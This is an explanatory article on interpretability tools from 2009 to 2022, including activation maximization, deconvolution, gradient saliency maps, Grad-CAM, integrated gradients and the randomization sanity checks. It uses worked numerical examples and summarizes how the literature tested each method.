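# Academic interpretability tools before and alongside mechanistic interpretability

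## What interpretability research was trying to explain

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them step by step until the outputs on example data are good enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that the people who build a network therefore decide how it learns but not what it learns.

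*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces attempts to interpret neural networks to the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues that popularized backpropagation as a way to train them. That paper also examined each weight of a trained network and worked out the rule each neuron had learned, which was feasible while networks were tiny. In the 1990s, researchers wrote programs to extract rules or decision trees from trained networks, but these stopped giving readable results once the networks grew. After the image classifier AlexNet appeared in 2012, many research groups came to share a few large, opaque models, and university groups built most of the early tools for explaining them.

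### A small image classifier

A network might sort greyscale photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into cats, dogs and trucks. Its input is 1,024 brightness values between 0 and 1. The first layer has eight filters, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights that slides across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the nine pixels under the grid by the corresponding weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. One filter might have the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row and a constant of zero. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the result is 0. On a patch with a black left column and a white right column, the result is 3. This filter responds to vertical edges with the dark side on the left.

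The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the results, called activations, change with every image. A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional network like this one, one channel, which is a filter with its grid of results. The second layer has sixteen filters that work on the eight channels below them instead of on pixels, so a unit there can respond to a combination of edges, such as a corner or a stripe. Real networks follow the same progression. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus inspected AlexNet and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns further up.

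The last layer averages each of the sixteen channels over the image, then uses one more set of weights to combine the averages into three scores called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck become probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. The whole network contains 1,299 weights and constants. Someone could read them all on a few printed pages and still not know which images the network would classify as cats.

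A gradient is a list of rates of change. During training, the computer calculates how fast the error changes with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The same method can calculate how fast an output changes with each pixel. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the cat logit from 4 to 4.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. The 1,024 pixel gradients, shown as a picture, are the simplest saliency map. More generally, an attribution is any score for how much an input feature or an internal component contributed to an output.

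### A small transformer

Current language models are transformers, and their parts have different names. Give a small one the text "The cat sat on the". It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each, the embedding; let that list have 64 entries. Two blocks follow, each with an attention layer of four heads and then an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, the plain kind of neural network). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, describe the 64 numbers at each token position as a "residual stream": every layer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts this in one line,

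$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after block $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention layer adds and $f_i^l$ what the MLP layer adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ on every position $j$ up to that point, and the weights sum to one. It computes a vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the stream at each position, mixes these vectors into $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue repeated patterns this way, and named them induction heads. After A B A B A, an induction head locates an earlier A and raises the score of B, the token that came next. Elhage and colleagues saw these heads only in models with at least two attention layers. An MLP layer transforms the stream at each position separately,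 typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so 256 here.

At the end, the model multiplies the last position's stream by one column of numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, which gives a logit for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. In the small model, each logit has eleven parts: one from the embedding, eight from the heads and two from the MLP layers. (This ignores constants and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) A lot of later work on attributing outputs to internal components relies on being able to split logits this way.

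The parts are hard to interpret even though they add together. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons communicate through the stream. Single neurons are often hard to label too, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

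### Three distinctions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For instance, a second network trained on explanations written by humans will produce convincing comments on the first network's decisions, even though nothing ties those comments to the first network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

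Asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot show whether it is faithful to the model, because they would need to understand the model already to judge that. Measuring whether explanations help people doesn't show it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasons.

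So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model treats two similar inputs alike only if it reasons about them alike, so its explanations for them should also be alike. The third, used to test heat maps, is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. A tester can then erase the top-scoring words and check whether the prediction changes. The first assumption looks the weakest. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical behaviour can run very different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on a shortcut. In that case, a method that explains them differently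 may be correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation method to be faithful for every model and input. An explanation approximates the model's computation and loses information, so it will differ from that computation on some inputs. They ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That is still hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes proxy measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

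The difference between correlation and intervention concerns the kind of evidence. Suppose that one second-layer unit of the image classifier is strongly active on pictures of cats and quiet on everything else. It is tempting to call it the cat unit, but the last layer may give it almost no weight. To find out, a researcher sets its activation to zero, lets the rest of the network run, and reads off the cat logit. A fall from 4 to 3.9 means that the unit hardly matters for this picture. A fall from 4 to 1 means that it matters a great deal. Mueller and colleagues write the quantity, known as the indirect effect, as

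$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is the measured output on input $x$, $z$ is the internal activation, $z_1$ is its natural value and $z_2$ is the value that the researcher forces on it. In the two cases above, the effects are 0.1 and 3. The researcher can set $z_2$ to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to the activation from a run on another input, which is called activation patching. The choice matters because the unit may never take the value zero in normal use.

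Probes show why the distinction is needed. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic evidence only after someone has intervened along the direction it found. They also warn that changing a behaviour by changing a component is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism, since several mechanisms may jointly produce the behaviour. Gradients are harder to classify. Mueller and colleagues classify saliency maps as correlational, but the gradient at a pixel does give the effect of an intervention, a vanishingly small change to that pixel. This may be a poor guide to the effect of removing the pixel.

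Interpretability research also differed in scope. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates work on the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" from work on "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" It puts Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP in the first group. Network dissection, which labels units by the concepts they respond to across many images, is in the second. A radiologist with one flagged scan needs an answer about that scan, but a developer who wants to know how the model will treat scans from another hospital needs something more general, which a collection of explanations of single decisions may not provide.

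*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares explanations of single outputs with behaviourism in psychology, which studied stimulus and response and left out mental representations. The paper does not rank one kind of work above the other. Both kinds began at about the same time, and they overlap. Class activation mapping, for example, uses a network's internal activations to show which region of one image led to its label. The scope of an explanation also does not depend on the kind of evidence used. Activation patching is an intervention, but patching on a single sentence explains, on its own, only a single output.

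### The tools, 2009 to 2022

The years below are those of publication; several tools circulated as preprints a year earlier.

- 2009: activation maximization, a search for the input that excites a chosen unit most, from Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Université de Montréal.
- 2014: deconvolutional visualization, which projects a unit's activation back to the pixels, from Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University.
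- 2014: gradient saliency maps, from Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman in the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford.
- 2015: layer-wise relevance propagation, which hands an output score back layer by layer to the pixels, from Sebastian Bach, Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and colleagues at the Technische Universität Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute.
- 2015 to 2017: probing classifiers, from several groups, among them Arne Köhn in Hamburg, Yossi Adi and Yoav Goldberg at Bar-Ilan, Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass at MIT, and Guillaume Alain and Bengio in Montréal.
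- 2016: LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, from Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin at the University of Washington.
- 2016 and 2017: class activation mapping, from Bolei Zhou, Antonio Torralba and colleagues at MIT, and its gradient-based successor Grad-CAM, from Ramprasaath Selvaraju, Dhruv Batra and colleagues at Georgia Tech.
- 2017: SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington.
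- 2017: integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, from Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan at Google.
- 2017: network dissection, from David Bau, Zhou, Torralba and colleagues at MIT.
- 2018: concept activation vectors, directions in a layer that stand for a concept the user picks, from Been Kim and colleagues at Google.
- 2020: causal mediation analysis of language models, from Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann, Belinkov and colleagues at Salesforce, Harvard and the Technion.
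- 2021: causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, from Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford.
- 2022: causal tracing and the fact-editing method ROME, from Kevin Meng, Bau, Alex Andonian and Belinkov at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion.

"Academic" is a loose label for this list. Two of the entries came entirely from Google. Batra and Devi Parikh of the Grad-CAM team also belonged to Facebook AI Research, two of Adi's co-authors worked at IBM, and Vig, the mediation paper's lead author, was at Salesforce. The Fraunhofer institute is not a university. A pseudonymous blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies a transformer's final step to its intermediate layers, and language-model researchers still use it.

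Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis, the study of how connected units carry out a computation, from saliency maps. The term first appeared in public late in this period, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes two technical senses. The narrow sense covers only research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations, while the broad sense covers any description of a model's internals. A probe without an intervention qualifies only under the broad sense. Some researchers want a standard stricter than the narrow sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, require explanations to be falsifiable, among other criteria. The term also names a community, which has been in a dispute over credit with an older community of language researchers.

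### How to judge a tool

The same four questions apply to every entry in the list: what the tool computes, what test it faced, what remained after the test, and who uses it now. The last two are easy to confuse. A method can be popular after failing a test because its users never heard of the failure or need it for something the test did not cover. Barez and colleagues, for instance, still recommend input attribution for debugging and first audits, but judge it insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

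"Survival" can also mean several things. Sometimes researchers still use the method itself, as with probes, which Barez and colleagues rank among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. Sometimes the original method falls out of favour but its idea is reused in a later one. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that gradient attribution, which Olah wanted to get away from, has come back as a tool for finding important components inside language models. And sometimes a test outlasts the claims that prompted it. Saliency maps led researchers to check whether an explanation changes when a model's weights are replaced with random ones. Early probes sometimes seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones, so researchers introduced baselines that a new probe now has to beat.

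## Images that show what a unit responds to

A first-layer filter is easy to inspect because its weights correspond to pixels and form a small picture. A deeper unit's weights correspond to other units, so they don't form a picture. A researcher can collect the photographs that activate the unit most, but must then decide how many to keep and guess what they have in common. It is also hard to tell which part of each photograph causes the activation, since often only part of it does. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed instead computing an image that strongly activates the unit.

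### Activation maximization

Their method, activation maximization, keeps the trained weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the input

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, and $\rho$ fixes the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The search starts from random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, moves the image a small step in that direction and rescales it to length $\rho$. It repeats this until the activation stops rising.

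The vertical-edge filter of the small classifier shows why the length has to be fixed. Doubling the contrast of an edge doubles the filter's activation, so a search without a limit would never end. With the limit, the best patch is a multiple of the filter itself: negative on the left, zero in the middle and positive on the right. (Erhan and colleagues let pixels leave the normal brightness range. On handwritten digits, forcing them to stay inside it gave worse results.)

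Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network on 28-by-28 images of digits and 12-by-12 patches of natural images, then tried the method on deeper units. They ran nine searches per unit from different random starts, and most ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. The searches produced digit-like shapes for some third-layer units in the digit networks and corners for some units in the patch networks. On 20-by-20 patches, however, the searches no longer ended at similar patterns. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

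Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, nevertheless got recognizable images from a large classifier. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They looked for an image $I$ that represents a whole class $c$:

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for the class, and the second term, called a regularizer, replaces the fixed length with a penalty on large pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit because the softmax probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less clear.

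### Why the search needs a regularizer, and what inversion showed

A penalty on large pixel values limits contrast but doesn't make an image smooth, since shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't stop the search from producing fine speckle when speckle raises the activation, as it often does. Photographs almost never contain such patterns, so training did little to reduce the network's response to them.

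Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, demonstrated the problem at Oxford with a related method. Instead of maximizing one unit, they recorded all the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ that a photograph $x_0$ produced in a layer, then searched from noise for an image with matching activations:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

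With a much weaker regularizer $R$, the activations still matched very closely, but the image barely resembled anything natural. So the network's activations alone do not rule out noise, and the regularizer has to. Mahendran and Vedaldi combined a penalty on extreme pixel values with total variation,

$$V(x) = \sum_{p} \left( a_p^2 + b_p^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

where $a_p$ is the difference in value between pixel $p$ and its neighbour to the right, and $b_p$ the difference from its neighbour below. Speckle is expensive under this penalty and an evenly coloured area costs nothing. They set $\beta$ to 2, which removed isolated spikes at the price of washed-out edges.

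The inversions show how much of a photograph each layer keeps. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from the activations of each layer in a close copy of AlexNet. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers resembled the original photograph, but became fuzzier with depth. Those from the last layers contained similar parts in new arrangements, and one flamingo became several at different positions and sizes. The mismatch in activations at the final layer was still only 8.5 per cent of the average distance between the activations of two photographs, so that layer hardly distinguishes images that look quite different to people. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the reconstruction and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

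### Deconvolution

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus at New York University used a method called a deconvolutional network to trace activations back to the pixels of real photographs. The networks they studied contained max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small region.

1. Run a photograph through the network. At each pooling step, record the position of the largest value in every region. These records are the switches.
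2. Choose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros around it. If a region held 1, 5, 2 and 0, the switch points to the second position, and a returning value of 3 becomes 0, 3, 0, 0.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread the values over the positions below.
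6. Repeat the last three steps, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of each unit back into pixels and printed the results next to the photographs that produced them. The projections for one fifth-layer unit showed that it responded to grass in the backgrounds of photographs that otherwise seemed to have little in common.

They also checked the projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph, and found that a unit's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure in its projection. The paper illustrates this with only three photographs. In one, the strongest fifth-layer unit responded to text on a car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

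Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve AlexNet. They found that its first layer covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when a filter samples an image too sparsely. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The share of validation images whose true label was missing from the network's five best guesses fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent. Their network also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the new filters may not account for the whole gain.

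Simonyan and colleagues then worked out that deconvolution is almost the same calculation as the gradient. The two differ only at the rectification step. Write $X_n$ for the input to that step on the forward pass and $R_{n+1}$ for the value coming back from above:

$$\text{gradient: } R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0) \qquad \text{deconvolution: } R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. If the forward input was −1 and the returning value is 2, the gradient is 0, but deconvolution passes on 2. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) raised the further objection that the switches come from a particular photograph, so the picture does not directly show what the unit has learned. The paper's alternative, guided backpropagation, applies both conditions. It later failed a randomization test.

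### From DeepDream to Circuits

Much of the later work on activation maximization developed better regularizers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Jason Yosinski and colleagues, combined several of them to get clearer images, and came with open-source software that also displayed a network's activations live from a webcam. Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched over the inputs of a second network that generates realistic pictures, instead of over pixels. In the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune argue that synthesis gives researchers more control over the content of their images. A generator makes the results look more natural, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the unit.

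The technique became widely known in 2015 through DeepDream, by Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google. DeepDream starts from a photograph rather than noise and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already responds to. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published *Feature Visualization*, which gave the technique its present name and described what became the usual method. They argued that synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do. For example, a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will be active on photographs of whole dog faces, so the photographs alone may not show whether it responds to the eyes or the face. The Circuits articles, which OpenAI researchers began publishing in 2020, relied on these images to study the units of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google.

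### Testing whether the images help

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the 2017 method on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 either strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

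In a second experiment, 23 participants answered correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs presented the same way. Experts did no better than laypeople. Units that Olah and colleagues had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones, which weakens the suspicion that published examples make the method look better than it is. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the questions were also about photographs, but Borowski and colleagues answer that users mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. Their questions were easy, though, because each pair contained one photograph from each end of the unit's activation range.

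Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used an intervention to test the claim about causes, which that experiment had not tested, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch hidden in a different place. Hiding one patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and hiding the other lowered it as little as possible. The participants, 323 crowd workers, had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responds to eyes rather than faces should have had an advantage.

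| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |

A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. The square patches were crude and may have hidden a small advantage for synthetic images, but the study found no sign of the causal insight that was supposed to justify using these images. Newer networks did not make the task easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine models in similar experiments and found no benefit from larger models or more training data.

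Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the network's response instead of people's. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They measured the similarity of activations in every layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. The differences continued into layers that respond to parts of objects, which suggests they were not limited to colour and texture, where they might be harmless. The test covered only one network, and only its output units, because the correct class is known for those.

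Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the synthetic images changed completely while behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. They also proved that someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, has no guarantee of predicting other activations better than by always guessing the midpoint, even if they know that the function is a trained neural network. For example, a unit that responds to every dog and a unit that responds to only one picture of a dog can both reach their maximum on that picture, so activation maximization cannot tell them apart. The proof describes the worst case, however. Borowski's participants did much better than chance, so the images do carry information about real units.

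Defenders of feature visualization treat the images as a source of hypotheses. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and later recommended combining it with other methods, including photographs. In their view, researchers study a network as natural scientists would, making claims about its units and keeping them until evidence refutes them. Geirhos and colleagues accept much of this and recommend the images for exploration but not for confirmation. The disagreement matters most when someone presents a picture as the evidence that a unit detects something. The tests give strong reason not to use pictures this way, but much less reason to avoid using them to decide what to test next.

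### Language models and current uses

Activation maximization is hard to apply to text because it changes the input in small steps. This works for pixels, which can be made slightly brighter, but most points between two token embeddings don't correspond to any word. Researchers who study language models therefore usually run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate a unit most. Other language models can then label the unit from these passages. This method has the same problems that Erhan and colleagues saw in collections of photographs. Someone still has to guess what the passages share, and the strongest examples may be unlike those that activate the unit at 70 per cent of its maximum.

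Vision researchers still use the original method. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) follows Erhan's gradient ascent almost unchanged. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It also adds a total variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values, and random changes to the image at every step. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes several neurons at once and uses the image as an intermediate step towards an explanation in words.

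Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) applied activation maximization to neuroscience in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used a vision network's activations to predict people's brain responses, measured with fMRI, then generated images that maximize the predicted response of a single small volume of cortex.

The regularizer is still a problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularizers can bias the images, and that methods which steer an image generator with a text prompt lose information. It proposes a replacement, but still favors synthesizing images over searching a large collection of photographs, because searching takes more computation and can miss the informative ones.

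## Gradient saliency maps and the tests they faced

Activation maximization follows the gradient step by step to change an image. A saliency map needs the gradient only once: it leaves the image alone and shows the gradient as a picture. Simonyan and colleagues applied both methods to a large classifier in the same paper. They justified the map by comparison with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear model approximates it:

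$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$, and $w$ contains one gradient for each pixel and colour channel. The map keeps the largest absolute value at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with gradients of 0.5, −2 and 1 gets a value of 2. Taking the absolute value hides whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score. This looked like a minor choice about display in 2013, but the verdict on one later method turned on it.

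Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to find objects. They took the top 5 per cent of pixels in a map as object and the bottom 30 per cent as background, then used colour to extend these regions, since a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent with five guesses per image, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, whose training had included object locations. The Oxford network was trained only on image labels, so its gradients clearly carry some information about where things are. This doesn't show that the maps are faithful, though, because a classifier may rely on the background, and a faithful map of it would then do badly in the contest.

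### What the later methods changed

Gradient maps are noisy, and they can also miss an input that matters because of what researchers call saturation. Suppose a network has one input and the output $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. The output rises with $x$ until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the map assigns the input no importance, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

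Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the input adds to the output. In the example it is 2 × 0 = 0, so it does not cure saturation here. SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradients of $N$ copies of the image with different random noise $g_n$:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + g_n)$$

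With noise of standard deviation 0.5, about 2.3 per cent of the copies in the example fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.023. SmoothGrad was mainly a way to get cleaner pictures.

Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass by combining the gradient's condition with deconvolution's. At each rectification step, it passes a value back only if both the forward input and the returning value are positive. If the forward input was 1 and the returning value is −2, the ordinary gradient passes back −2, but guided backpropagation passes back 0. It therefore drops every neuron that counts against the chosen output. The pictures are much sharper, but they no longer show the gradient of the score.

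Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where units tend to respond to parts of objects but still have a position in the image. For each channel $A^k$ with $Z$ positions, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ and uses the average as a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

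Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −1 for the class cat. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the map has the value 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. Where they are 1 and 3, the sum is −2.5, and the map shows 0 because Grad-CAM sets negative sums to 0. The map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the paper's networks, which the program stretches over the image. For a network like the small classifier, whose last layer averages each channel, the map is the same as the earlier class activation map up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other final layers, without retraining them.

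On a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal for each. Selvaraju and colleagues also used maps from VGG-16, a large classifier from Oxford, to draw boxes around objects. With one guess per image, the error was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 61.1 per cent for plain gradients. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation picture and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

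### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation directly. Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between the two and multiplies by the distance:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

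In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With any number of inputs, the attributions add up to this change, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

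Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms because they could not find a satisfactory way to test it by experiment. If a researcher alters the top-scoring pixels and the class score falls, the cause may be that the altered image is unlike any in the network's training data. Their first axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the saturation example, and guided backpropagation can violate it too. The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, which layer-wise relevance propagation does not guarantee.

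Other methods also satisfy both axioms. Gradients can be averaged along a curved path, and the results still add up. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, also treats such inputs equally, but it averages over several paths. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the whole line. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

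*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews this proof along with three others that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published in 2025. It considers the case for the straight line stronger than before because different sets of axioms lead to the same method, but notes that every proof fixes the kind of attribution and path in advance. The method also requires choosing a baseline. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a perfectly black cat on snow gets no credit and the snow gets all of it.

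Implementation invariance requires integrated gradients to produce the same map for any two networks that give the same output for every input, even if their internal computations differ. The method can therefore at best describe how the output depends on the input, not how the network computes it.

### Randomizing the network

By 2018, there were many saliency methods and no agreed way to choose among them, so people often chose by visual appeal. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a Google Brain workshop paper, reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) expanded this work into two tests.

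The first test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, the researchers randomized the output layer, then the layer below it, and so on until no trained weights remained. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

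In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing images, then trained networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can only do this by memorizing, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. Their maps should therefore differ from those of a normally trained network. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its explanation of a scan is the same as that of a model trained on the correct diagnoses, the explanation cannot reflect how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

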